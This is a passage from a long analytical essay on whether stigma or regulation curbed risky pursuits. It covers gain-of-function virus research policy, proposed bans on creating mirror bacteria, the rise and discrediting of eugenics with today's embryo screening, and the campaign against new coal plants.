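| 2024 policy | Germs with enhanced pandemic potential, and a wider range of dual-use work | Special review, but the policy never took effect |
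| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if the work meets both conditions | No federal funding |

An institution that breaks the 2026 policy can lose its current federal funding and access to new life sciences money for up to five years. Researchers who get a forbidden result by accident must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. But the government would need a new law to ban privately funded work. The policy also does not ban designing a new germ on a computer, although the White House will set up a group to monitor how AI and biology are combining (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

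The rules were still incomplete in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until NIH publishes its own guidance and the review body exists. Agencies were due to publish their guidance in mid-November, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, was still advising institutions to watch for it then. By that point the 40 projects had been on hold for sixteen months.

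### Disgrace, regulation or party politics?

The regulations have affected funding much more than any stigma has. NIH suspended the tuberculosis researchers' grants, but the researchers kept their reputations, and even opponents of gain-of-function research took their side. Allen Segal of the ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, fears that the new penalties will drive scientists away from valuable work, but that would be a response to punishment rather than to disgrace.

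Among scientists, the people most closely associated with the dangerous experiments have done well. Leading journals published both ferret papers, and the US National Academy of Sciences elected Kawaoka a foreign associate in 2013, the year the voluntary pause ended. Jeffery Taubenberger helped reconstruct the 1918 flu virus, which is now a standard example of forbidden work. In 2025 the administration that later forbade such work put him in charge of NIH's infectious disease institute, to the dismay of Ebright's allies. Professional bodies also defend the research openly, which suggests that the profession is not ashamed of it. In July 2026 the ASM said the new policy would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks.

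EcoHealth Alliance comes closest to having been disgraced. At a House hearing in May 2024, members of both parties attacked its president, Peter Daszak. HHS suspended the charity's federal funding that month, and in January 2025 barred it and Daszak from federal money for five years. The charity had already dismissed him. HHS cited failures to monitor and report the work in Wuhan, so this was partly a penalty for breaking the terms of a grant. But other charities have filed late reports without becoming notorious, and EcoHealth became notorious because of unconfirmed suspicions about Covid-19.

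The phrase "gain-of-function" carries a stigma. Fauci and Boston University both denied that it applied to their work, which they would have had less reason to do if it were a neutral technical term. The change of wording in 2024 also looks like an attempt to avoid the stigma, though it may be a poor example of euphemism, since the old phrase was vague. The 2026 policy brought the phrase back with "dangerous" in front of it, which implies that some gain-of-function research is not dangerous.

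Party politics explains some of the hostility. Before Covid-19 there was no clear party line. Obama's administration imposed the 2014 pause, Trump's first administration lifted it, and the scientists who signed petitions on either side did not divide by party. Now debate about the research includes accusations against named opponents. Nine days after the government issued the 2026 policy, Fauci again appeared before a Senate committee (Zdan, 2026, *Fauci Hearing Brings Renewed Scrutiny to Risky Gain-of-Function Research*, The New York Sun). Suspicion of the Wuhan laboratory is less partisan. In a 2021 Politico and Harvard poll, 52 per cent of American adults thought the virus had come from a laboratory, and Democrats were about as likely to think so as the public as a whole. But the poll question was about the virus's origin, and someone can believe there was a laboratory accident without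 thinking the research was shameful.

The evidence of stigma would be stronger if virologists were giving up permitted, funded experiments for fear of what colleagues would think, but few, if any, have said they are. The term "gain-of-function" is therefore stigmatized, as are a few people and institutions, but among the scientists who do the work, the research is mostly regulated rather than stigmatized.

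### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Life almost always uses only one of the two. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, which interest drug companies because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be built from such molecules throughout and could reproduce, but nobody has made one.

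In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly work by recognising the shapes of molecules, so a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules might escape all of them and spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought creating one was at least a decade away. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they did not believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

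The scientists opposed only the creation of mirror life. They wanted work on mirror molecules for medicine and research on building ordinary synthetic cells to continue, according to slides from the National Academies. A conference in Paris in June 2025 took the same position. "Research to create mirror life should not be pursued," said Margaret Buckingham, who chairs the ethics committee of the Institut Pasteur. Scientists planned further meetings in Manchester and Singapore. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for "red lines" before mirror life becomes feasible, in a brief published by the United Nations University, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convened an international group to draft policies for preventing it.

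Ireland's (2026) article for BBC Science Focus, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass's remark that nearly everyone thinks so. The American policy of July 2026 denies federal funding for creating mirror organisms because it counts this as making a biological agent more harmful. But the *Science* report on that policy found that no government had yet passed a law against the research, and that some scientists thought a ban premature. Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of Mirror Life*, a preview of the Manchester meeting, reports that others argue well-chosen restrictions could let research continue safely.

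### Did it help that nobody had made one?

Scientists reached broad agreement on mirror bacteria within about a year, but they have argued about gain-of-function research since 2011. One reason is probably that mirror bacteria are a clearer target. A laboratory either has a living mirror cell or does not, and a chemist who makes mirror molecules for drugs can condemn the cell without giving up the molecules. A virologist who condemns "altering the host range" of a virus may also be condemning a colleague's work adapting viruses to infect mice.

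Timing probably mattered too. When the public heard about the ferret experiments, the viruses already existed, and two well-known scientists had papers in press and reputations to defend. When the warning about mirror bacteria came out, nobody had a grant or a product that depended on making one, and some of the few people who might have wanted to make one signed the warning. There was also no accident for politicians to blame on one another.

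However, mirror life also differs from gain-of-function research in other ways. The possible harm is much greater, since the scientists feared for animals and plants as well as people, and the benefits of a whole mirror cell are much more speculative. Any of these differences might have been enough to produce agreement. The agreement is also untested, because nobody can yet make mirror bacteria. The 1899 Hague promise not to use gas shells also came before the weapon existed, and it did not prevent the gas attack at Ypres. Nobody has yet broken the norm against making mirror bacteria, so any disgrace for doing so is still only a prediction.

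There is less agreement about earlier steps that have other uses. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins. A mirror-image ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine, but building one would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some scientists regard it as a line that nobody should cross, according to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Swiss foundation GESDA, argues for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules that try to anticipate every danger, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A ban on mirror ribosomes would also be a clear line, but it would deprive some drug developers of a tool they want, and a ribosome cannot reproduce or infect anyone.

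## What became taboo when eugenics was discredited?

Eugenics, the effort to improve the human population by influencing who has children, had university chairs, journals and laws by the 1920s. Mirror bacteria, by contrast, are one kind of organism, which the scientists who oppose them want to forbid before anyone makes it. Today hardly anyone will accept the eugenics label, and no other case comes as close to a taboo on an entire field of science and policy. But people condemned some parts of the field much more than others.

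### A respectable programme

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Its supporters wanted people they judged fit to have more children and people they judged unfit to have fewer. The Eugenics Education Society, founded in London in 1907, had more than 1,000 members by 1914, including many doctors, teachers, clergy and politicians. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, welcomed delegates to the first international eugenics congress in London in 1912. He later became the first president of the Genetical Society, the professional body for British geneticists, according to Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026), in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*. Karl Pearson, the first Galton Chair of Eugenics at University College London, founded the journal *Annals of Eugenics* in 1925. The second, Ronald Fisher, invented statistical methods that scientists still use.

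Eugenics had support across the political spectrum. Levine and Bashford (2010), in their *Introduction* to the Oxford handbook on eugenics, think it was probably tied as closely to the left as to the Nazis, because it promised to solve social problems with science. By the 1930s, sterilizing people deemed defective was legal in many American states and Canadian provinces, in Scandinavia, in Germany and in the Mexican state of Veracruz. Doctors operated mostly on patients in institutions. The US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927 by eight votes to one. In 1931, by contrast, Britain's parliament rejected a bill for the voluntary sterilization of "mental defectives" by 167 votes to 89.

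### Did better science discredit it?

Geneticists' discovery of how complicated heredity is may not fully explain why eugenics collapsed, though some geneticists did attack it. The biologist Lancelot Hogben published a fierce critique in 1931. The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose studied 1,280 patients at an institution in Colchester and reported in 1938 that "mental defect" had a great variety of causes, many of them not genetic.

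But the same science could support either side, as a dispute about sterilization shows. Suppose a condition appears only in people who inherit a faulty gene from both parents, and one in ten copies of the gene is faulty. Then 1 person in 100 has the condition. If nobody with the condition has children, the faulty share falls to one copy in 11 in the next generation, then one in 12, then one in 13. The share of people affected falls to 1 in 121, then 1 in 144, then 1 in 169. This is a cut of 17 per cent in one generation and 41 per cent in three, which matches the figures Fisher published in 1924 to show that sterilization would work.

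Progress then slows, because most of the remaining faulty copies are in healthy carriers, who have only one each. The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett had calculated that reducing a rarer condition from 3 people in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. Opponents of eugenics quoted this as proof that sterilization was futile. Punnett, a eugenicist, instead saw it as a reason to find the healthy carriers and restrict their reproduction too.

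Both calculations wrongly assumed that "feeble-mindedness" was a single inherited condition. Penrose later used Fisher's own statistical methods to argue that a slightly better environment could easily outweigh any effect of selection. Aylward and colleagues conclude that advances in genetics helped both advocates and critics of eugenics, and this dispute supports their conclusion.

Geneticists as a profession did not condemn what was happening in Germany either. In 1934 a member of the Genetical Society, angry at Nazi claims about "Jewish blood", proposed letting its committee comment on statements about heredity in the press. The society rejected the motion, ten votes to five. Its president, J. B. S. Haldane, opposed the Nazis in public but feared that a protest would split the society.

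### What Nuremberg and UNESCO condemned

Germany's sterilization law of July 1933 set up special courts, and surgeons sterilized about 400,000 people under it. In 1939 the government began killing disabled children and then adults in asylums, and had murdered more than 200,000 disabled people by the end of the war. The medical profession was deeply involved, and Moses and Stone report in *Eugenics and genocide* that 45 per cent of German doctors joined the Nazi party.

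The Americans put 23 people, most of them doctors, on trial at Nuremberg in December 1946. Judges convicted 16 and sentenced seven of them to death. The prosecutors had charged them with killing patients and with cruel experiments on prisoners, including tests of quick ways to sterilize large numbers of people. They did not treat the 1933 sterilization law as a crime. Doing so would have been awkward because the law resembled others still in force in the United States, and defence lawyers used the resemblance in their arguments. According to Moses and Stone, most of the guilty doctors went on practising after the war.

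UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, issued statements on race in 1950 and 1951. The first called race more a social myth than a biological fact, and the second found no basis for believing that human groups differ in inborn mental capacity. Fisher dissented, insisting that science gave "a firm basis" for believing that they do. In 1948 he had also written a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist who had worked under the Nazis. In it he defended the Nazis' wish to eliminate "manifest defectives". Neither opinion did much harm to his standing, and he was knighted in 1952.

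The UNESCO statements condemned the ranking of races, but Levine and Bashford point out that most eugenic measures had targeted poor, disabled or mentally ill people of the majority race. Julian Huxley, UNESCO's first director and a eugenicist, wrote in 1946 that a radical eugenic policy would be politically and psychologically impossible for many years, and that UNESCO should help make the unthinkable thinkable. Huxley regretted this, which makes his remark good evidence of a taboo.

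### The word goes first

In 1945 Penrose became the third Galton Professor of Eugenics, a title that embarrassed him. He avoided using the department's headed paper, and in 1954 he renamed its journal *Annals of Human Genetics*. Renaming the department required altering the terms of Galton's bequest, which horrified the university's administrators, and it did not become the Department of Human Genetics and Biometry until 1963.

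Others kept the word for longer. The American journal *Eugenics Quarterly* began publishing in 1954, the year Penrose's journal dropped the word, according to *Mapping the postwar legacies of eugenics in socialist countries*. *Eugenics Quarterly* became *Social Biology* in 1969, a year after Frederick Osborn, a leading American eugenicist, wrote that eugenic goals were most likely to succeed under another name. Britain's Eugenics Society renamed itself the Galton Institute in 1989 and dropped Galton's name in 2021.

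Meanwhile the operations continued, as these approximate figures show:

| Country | Years of eugenic sterilization | People sterilized |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1934 to 1945 | 400,000 |
| United States | 1907 to the early 1980s | More than 60,000 |
| Sweden | 1935 to 1975 | 63,000, including some who chose it freely |
| Japan | 1948 to 1996 | 16,520 without consent |

Three years after the war, Japan passed a eugenics law to prevent "the birth of inferior descendants", according to TheCollector's *Eugenics after the Nazis?*. North Carolina sterilized about 7,600 people, most of them after 1945.

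The cases of individual victims did more than the Nuremberg trials to end the American programmes. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilized two black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who couldn't read, had marked an X on a form that she thought was for contraceptive injections. The family sued, newspapers and Congress took up the case, and the federal government had to write rules on consent. Sweden abandoned its sterilization law in the mid-1970s, but there was little sense of disgrace until 1997, when the journalist Maciej Zaremba described the programme in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. The government agreed to compensate victims two years later.

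### Was 1945 a break?

Historians used to write as if eugenics had been discredited. There is a reasonable case for this, since its scientific standing fell quickly. By the 1950s, the historian Diane Paul writes, eugenics "had lost its scientific status". Some scholars date the decline to before the Second World War and credit critics such as Hogben and Penrose.

Recent historians mostly stress that eugenics continued after it was discredited. Aylward and colleagues point to the sterilizations in the United States and Canada, and to eugenic ideas that still influenced mainstream research. Bashford's *Epilogue* (2012) to the Oxford handbook traces eugenics into genetic counselling, infertility research and medical genetics.

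The continuity view is stronger on what governments and doctors did, at least until the 1970s, than when it relies on resemblances between eugenics and later practices. Many genetic counsellors worked in institutions that eugenicists had founded, but a counsellor who explains a risk and leaves the decision to the parents is not doing what a sterilization board did. There was also a real break in language, and people who couldn't use the word "eugenics" found it harder to argue in public for the population-wide aims it stood for. That break did not happen all at once. In 1952 a eugenicist could still hold a knighthood, and University College London did not take the names of Galton and Pearson off its buildings until 2020.

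### What the stigma covers now

The word "eugenics" is stigmatized, at least in the West. In 1993 the Chinese government drafted a law on "eugenics and health protection". After foreign protests, it passed the law in 1994 under a title about the health of mothers and infants. The law still required couples with some serious hereditary diseases to accept long-term contraception or sterilization if they wanted to marry. In Chinese, the usual term for eugenics was still a fairly ordinary one for having healthy babies.

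In Britain, the journalist Toby Young, who had argued for "progressive eugenics", resigned from a new post at the universities regulator within days of his appointment in January 2018. The word "eugenics" was only part of the controversy, because Young had also written crude tweets. The Conversation's *Progressive eugenics is hardly history* concedes that the toxicity of eugenics is "well deserved", but argues that this toxicity hides how many reformers once embraced eugenics.

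State coercion is also stigmatized, and the stigma applies to the practice itself. Some Western geneticists boycotted a world congress in Beijing in 1998 over the Chinese law, although its title no longer mentioned eugenics. Between 2005 and 2013, surgeons sterilized 144 women from California's prisons, and the state auditor found that at least 39 of them had not lawfully consented. The legislature banned sterilization for birth control in prisons in 2014 and later paid compensation. Nobody in authority defended the operations as good for the population, as many officials would have in 1930.

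Selection is much harder to classify. *Looking into the shadow* (Cavaliere, 2018) compares the arguments of scholars who defend reproductive technologies with those of scholars who condemn them. Both groups think the old eugenics was wrong, but defenders mainly blame coercion, bad science, racism and putting the population before the individual, while critics mainly blame contempt for disabled people and minorities, and the wish to perfect the human stock. A couple who freely choose a test may be repeating the wrongs of the old eugenics if the critics are right, but not if the defenders are.

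### Prenatal screening

Most European countries offer pregnant women screening for conditions such as Down's syndrome, which blood tests can detect from about ten weeks (Porneso, 2026, in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). Denmark has offered screening to all pregnant women since 2004. More than 95 per cent of those who learn that the fetus has Down's syndrome end the pregnancy.

Critics can say that a free society has thereby achieved more selection than the sterilization boards did. They also argue that offering a test with public money is a kind of state policy, and that doctors may press women to accept it. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* notes that old eugenic campaigns tried to prevent the births of people whose impairments we now call disabilities. Some disabled people see the same judgement in screening programmes. Defenders reply that the woman decides,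 that she may refuse the test, and that her reasons usually concern her own family rather than the national stock. Down's syndrome also rarely runs in families, so screening for it has almost no effect on the next generation's genes.

Defenders of prenatal screening are right that the freedom to refuse makes a large moral difference. It doesn't answer the objection about disabled people, because many free choices can still leave a minority smaller and lonelier. But screening seems to carry little shame. Hospitals offer it openly, and most women accept it without hiding the fact. Where ending a pregnancy after a diagnosis is shameful, the reason is usually a belief about abortion that would apply to a healthy fetus too.

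### Choosing among embryos

Couples using in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos, and since the early 1990s clinics have been able to test them for diseases caused by a single gene. Companies now also offer polygenic screening, which estimates an embryo's risk of common diseases by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Some also predict traits. Nucleus Genomics, an American company whose slogan is "have your best baby", says it can screen for about 2,000 diseases and predict height, body mass index and intelligence (CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026)).

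Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, but adds that this doesn't prove a real benefit. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, parents would gain only about half of it on average compared with picking at random, even if the model were right.

In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), the American Society for Reproductive Medicine says that clinics should not offer polygenic embryo screening at this time. It gives the example of type 1 diabetes, which affects about 34 Americans in 10,000. Screening might cut that risk by 35 per cent, to about 22 in 10,000, so more than 800 couples would have to choose an embryo this way to prevent one case. The European fertility society, ESHRE, supports geneticists who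 call such screening "unproven and unethical".

Much of this criticism concerns evidence. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) expressly excluded ethical questions from its statement on the technique. Objections based on evidence no longer hold if the predictions improve, just as the argument that machines can't recognise civilians may no longer hold when sensors improve. ASRM also worries about discrimination against disabled people, which better statistics wouldn't prevent, and says flatly that clinics should not use the test to select traits.

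A ban on trait selection is hard to define because the difference between a trait and a disease is partly one of degree. Doctors diagnose obesity by body mass index, and low intelligence is a disability only when it is very low. Britain's fertility regulator avoids this problem by listing the conditions that clinics may test for. Some British couples have nonetheless asked clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to American companies for scoring.

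Gene editing has provoked a much sharper response than embryo testing. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, scientists around the world condemned him within days, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Concerns about safety and his secrecy explain part of the outrage. But he had also crossed a clear line, whereas embryo testing expanded in stages from single genes to risk scores to IQ, and at each stage couples were already choosing among embryos.

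Critics have tried to attach the stigma of eugenics to the new embryo-selection companies. The science writer Philip Ball titled a 2026 piece *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*. Others criticize the companies without using the word. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, complains that start-ups press parents to make their children compete from the beginning of life, and D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, points out that some families are buying a possible advantage others can't afford. If selection itself were taboo, the companies would at least have to be discreet, but they advertise and raise money from well-known investors.

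### How an atrocity can excuse the milder version

Eugenics is evidence that a gradual programme can become shameful. It worked through thousands of small decisions over generations, and there was no single day when it went too far. Still, the worst disgrace attached to killings that people could date, photograph and prosecute, and after that to particular operations on particular people. Reformers who wanted to end sterilization did best when they could point to a girl of 12 and a form marked with an X. The aim of improving a population has no such victim, which may be why it could survive under other names. Stigma may not require an atrocity, since slavery and smoking became shameful without any single one, but it took a war and more than thirty years for stigma to stop most of the sterilizations.

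After the war, leading scientists in Scandinavia insisted that their sterilizations were fundamentally different from Germany's and needed no reform, according to TheCollector. They were partly right, since they had not murdered anyone, and the comparison with Nazi crimes helped keep the sterilization laws in force until the 1970s. A campaign that relies on one extreme example may leave people who do less harm feeling innocent.

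Governments also gave up rather little when they closed sterilization boards, because few people had ever wanted to be sterilized for the good of the race and there was no large public demand for the boards. Parents did want healthy children, and doctors kept helping them have them. The stigma attached to what the state had done to people against their will, and much less to what people wanted for themselves.

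## Has stigma slowed the building of new coal plants?

Coal is harder to stigmatize than sterilization boards, which few people ever wanted, because nearly everyone wants electricity and coal generates about a third of the world's supply. The world used a record 8.84 billion tonnes of coal in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026*. Burning coal is a gradual process that billions of people share in, so it is hard to blame any one of them. The campaign against fossil fuels is probably the closest anyone has come to stigmatizing a continuous activity that a whole modern economy depends on.

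### Why campaigners chose the new plant

For years climate diplomats argued over global limits, such as two degrees of warming or a concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Most voters can't picture these quantities, and no particular person exceeds them. After the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference ended without a binding agreement, many campaigners began demanding outright bans on the fuels themselves, such as "no new coal". Scholars call these anti-fossil-fuel norms.

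In "No new coal", the new plant is a countable proxy for the gradual process of burning coal. A plant has an owner, an address, a lender and a day when construction starts. The decision to build one also commits the owner to decades of burning coal. A one-gigawatt plant that runs half the time generates about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year. At roughly 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it will emit about 150 million tonnes over forty years.

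Coal plants also harm their neighbours with soot and ash, so farmers, doctors and churches that would never march about the climate may join a campaign against a particular plant. Campaigners can also succeed in blocking a plant, which motivates them to continue.

Anyone can check the count, because the database behind Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* (2026) lists every known coal unit of at least 30 megawatts, including every one proposed since 2010. The organisation openly supports the move to clean energy, but the IEA and the World Bank use its data. The database therefore does for coal what the thermometer in Harvard Square could do for flip-flops, and some people hope a public list of large data centres could do the same for AI.

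Tobin, Paterson and VanDeveer (2025), in *Politicizing Coal Burning*, identify four common demands on governments, companies and banks: stop building coal plants, stop financing them, announce a date by which coal burning will end, and report progress. Defying either of the first two takes a discrete act. Governments have less often banned coal mining or exports.

### Why some of these norms did better than others

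Moral argument alone has not spread these norms very far. Blondeel, Colgan and Van de Graaf (2019), in *What Drives Norm Success*, argue that a norm spreads when its promoters can present it as the solution to another problem their audience already has. Neither of the two campaigns they studied was specifically about coal plants.

The first urged governments to stop subsidising fossil fuels. In 1994 the environment ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed the idea, but their leaders ignored it. In 2009 the leaders of the larger G20 promised to phase out such subsidies, because the financial crisis had left them looking for budget cuts. More than forty countries later began reforms. The IEA calculated that consumer subsidies were $493 billion in 2014 and would have been $610 billion without the reforms made since 2009.

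The second campaign asked investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. It began in 2011 with students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, and the writer Bill McKibben argued that "it is wrong to profit from this wreckage". Churches and foundations responded first. Many ordinary investors took notice only after 2015, when Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, warned that climate policy could leave them holding worthless assets.

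By May 2019 more than a thousand institutions with $8.77 trillion in combined assets had promised to divest, but little of that money had been in fossil fuels. Blondeel and colleagues found no systematic evidence that the campaign had made it more expensive for the industry to raise money, but they did find that investors who kept their shares felt they had to justify it, which is a sign of a norm. Harvard first refused to divest, then in 2017 paused new fossil fuel investments while keeping the ones it had, evidently because its managers found it easier to stop buying than to sell.

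### Promises about coal

In November 2017 Britain and Canada launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to phase out coal power without carbon capture. It started with 27 governments and other bodies, and by 2024 almost sixty states belonged. Tobin and colleagues call many of the early promises "cheap signals", because members such as Sweden and California burnt little or no coal when they joined. Later members had more coal power to give up. South Korea, which had more than 40 gigawatts of coal plants, pledged in 2025 to close them by 2040. But joining doesn't bind a later government. The United States announced in 2023 that it would join, and in 2025 it was the only major economy to increase its coal power.

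The promises about finance were more specific. The World Bank largely stopped lending directly to coal plants in 2013, which left Japan, South Korea and China as the main public lenders for plants in other countries. In April 2021 South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, promised to end this lending. Japan accepted a similar G7 commitment that June. In September Xi Jinping told the UN General Assembly that China would not build new coal power projects abroad.

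China made no such promise about plants at home, where provincial governments approved a wave of them in 2022 and 2023. Xi's promise is reasonable evidence of stigma, since China clearly did not think coal plants too expensive or too dirty to build. Building them in other countries had begun to hurt its reputation. But the promise required China to give up fairly little, because many of the foreign projects were already in trouble.

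The UN climate agreements have been vaguer. The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not mention coal. At Glasgow in 2021, the draft called for countries to "phase out" coal power without carbon capture, and Ember, an energy think tank, notes that Australia, the United States, Poland and Japan all accepted this. In the last hours India, with support from China, had the wording changed to "phase down", which lets a government burn slightly less coal and claim to have complied without ever having to reach zero.

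van Asselt and Green (2023), in *COP26 and the dynamics of anti‐fossil fuel norms*, still regard Glasgow as an important change, because fossil fuels had long stayed outside the focus of the UN talks. At Dubai in 2023 governments agreed on "transitioning away from fossil fuels", which covers oil and gas as well. Producers had kept "phase out" from the text again, and nobody could say on what day a country would be in breach of it.

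### What developers have built and cancelled

The number of countries proposing or building coal plants fell from 75 in 2014 to 32 in 2025. It was still 32 at the end of June 2026 (Hummer 2026, *New data insights*). The following figures come from Global Energy Monitor and are in gigawatts, one of which is about the output of a large generating unit.

| Coal power capacity (GW) | China | India | Rest of the world |
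|---|---|---|---|
| Operating at the end of 2025 | 1,239 | 250 | 714 |
| Cancelled since 2010 | 571 | 584 | 638 |
| Proposed or revived in 2025 | 162 | 28 | 14 |
| Cancelled in 2025 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Began operating in 2025 | 78 | 10 | 9 |
| Under construction at the end of 2025 | 206 | 23 | 13 |

Outside China and India, developers cancelled nearly twice as much coal capacity in 2025 as they brought into operation. Türkiye, for example, had more than 70 proposed plants in 2015 and has cancelled 96 gigawatts since 2010, more than four times the capacity it operates. In 2026, when it was due to host the UN climate conference, it had almost no proposals left, but a company started planning a one-gigawatt expansion in June.

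Cancellations alone are weak evidence of stigma. Developers everywhere announce more plants than they build, and China has cancelled 571 gigawatts even though coal carries little stigma there. Outside China and India, few new proposals have replaced the cancelled ones, which is better evidence.

Coal use has not fallen, even though fewer countries are building coal plants. The IEA expects the world to use 8.94 billion tonnes in 2026, another record, and slightly less in 2027. China burns more than half of it. In the first half of 2026, China accounted for 85 per cent of the new coal capacity that began operating, and India started building 21.6 gigawatts, as much as in the previous seven years combined.

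### Disgrace or price?

Coal would have declined even without a campaign against it. American coal use began to fall in the 2000s as shale gas became cheap. Ember (2024) calculated that growth in solar and wind power accounted for 87 per cent of the fall in coal power in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where coal's share of electricity dropped from 36 per cent in 2007 to 17 per cent in 2023. The calculation does not explain why they replaced coal. Governments had subsidised solar and wind for years, partly because voters disliked coal, and the subsidies helped make them cheap.

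Stigma can also make coal plants more expensive to finance. Suppose a developer borrows $2 billion for a one-gigawatt plant and repays it over twenty years. At 5 per cent interest, the payments are about $160 million a year. If the more scrupulous banks refuse to lend and the rest charge 8 per cent, the payments rise to about $204 million. For a plant generating 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year, that adds about $10 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, which might be enough to make solar power the better buy. If the developer then cancelled the plant, an economist looking only at the final costs would attribute the decision to price rather than stigma.

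Nearly half of 317 large financial institutions had some coal policy by the end of 2025, so stigma has plausibly slowed the building of new coal plants somewhat. But commercial banks provided $385 billion to the coal industry between 2022 and 2024. The stigma among bankers also depended on their audience. After American Republicans attacked climate commitments, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase replaced their bans on financing thermal coal with case-by-case reviews.

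Lægreid, Cherp and Jewell (2023) come closer to separating cause from effect in *Coal phase-out pledges follow peak coal*, which examines sixty years of coal capacity in 56 countries that produce 99 per cent of the world's coal power. Governments usually promised to give up coal after their capacity had peaked. The national peaks were also spread evenly over the decades, whereas they should have clustered in the 2010s if the campaigns had been the main cause.

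This is strong evidence against the idea that pledges started the decline, but weaker evidence about what happened next, since a pledge made after the peak may still stop a country from going back to coal. A test of that came in 2026, when war in the Middle East disrupted gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, making gas expensive and leading some countries to burn more coal. South Korea's coal power rose by 30 per cent in the first quarter compared with a year earlier, partly because fewer of its nuclear reactors were running. But outside China and India, developers proposed only 10.6 gigawatts of new coal plants in the first half of the year, up from 10 gigawatts in the same period of 2025.

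Governments thus turned back to their existing coal plants, but hardly anyone planned new ones. A stigma against building coal plants, but not against burning coal, would explain this. So would cost, because a few months of expensive gas don't justify a plant that takes years to build and decades to pay for. The two explanations are hard to tell apart until a new coal plant is clearly the cheapest choice for a country that has renounced building them.

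Price probably explains most of the decline in new coal plants. The norm against building them has probably contributed most where projects depended on foreign public lenders. Few of the people who turned projects down have said in private that they would have gone ahead if not for the stigma.

### What the proxy misses

A rule against new plants does not stigmatise the owners of old ones, and may even protect them from competition. Economists noticed a similar effect in the United States, where the Clean Air Act of 1970 set stricter limits for new plants and so gave companies a reason to keep old ones running. In 2025 nearly 70 per cent of the coal units due to close worldwide stayed open, and the figure for the European Union was 69 per cent. The 4.9 gigawatts that closed in the first half of 2026 were the lowest half-year total since the count began in 2015. European governments were worried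 about energy supplies and the American government ordered five plants to stay open, and these reasons mattered more than the norm of "no new coal". But that norm gave critics little ground to object, because keeping an old plant open does not break it.

An old coal plant that turns 33 per cent of the coal's energy into electricity burns about a third more coal for the same output than a modern one at 45 per cent. Replacing it would reduce emissions at first, although the new plant might then run until the 2060s. Campaigners accept losing that early reduction because allowing "efficient" plants would bring back the argument over how much pollution is acceptable.

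Announcing a limit in advance can also prompt a rush to build before it takes effect. Proposals for new coal plants in China reached a record in 2025, partly because developers were trying to get ahead of expected restrictions, a practice known there as "storming the peak". Exceptions can weaken a limit too. In 2020 the Philippines stopped issuing permits for coal plants on new sites, but it has since allowed several projects to proceed.

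China and India now account for 95 per cent of the coal capacity under construction, up from 67 per cent in 2017. They build mostly for their own consumers, and electricity can't easily cross an ocean, so stigma hasn't simply pushed building into those countries. But metals made with coal power can be shipped. Smelters in Indonesia, many of them Chinese-owned, run on private coal plants off the public grid. More than three-quarters of the coal capacity that Indonesia plans or is building is for industry of this kind. So China's promise not to build coal power abroad has left a large gap for plants that belong to factories.

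The number of new plants can also move in the opposite direction from the harm. In 2025 the world's coal capacity grew by 3.5 per cent while coal-fired generation fell by 0.6 per cent, because China and India met most of their new demand with wind and solar power and ran their coal plants less. In 2026 the world is burning more coal, partly by running existing plants harder. Judging the campaign only by new plants would have made 2025 look worse than it was, and might miss some of the damage in 2026.

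Many people in poorer countries find the proxy unfair, since rich countries built their plants before the norm against new ones existed. The United States had 187 gigawatts of coal plants at the end of 2025, and developers there have proposed only a few more, so it could condemn new coal while giving up little. Bangladesh, with half the population, operates about 7 gigawatts and has cancelled more than four times that capacity since 2010. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly favours countries that acquired nuclear weapons early. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI 2022) warns that blanket rules against coal can overlook such differences. Campaigners can answer that coal smoke mostly harms the people who live near it and that solar power is now often cheaper, but a government short of electricity may still want help to pay for a coal plant.

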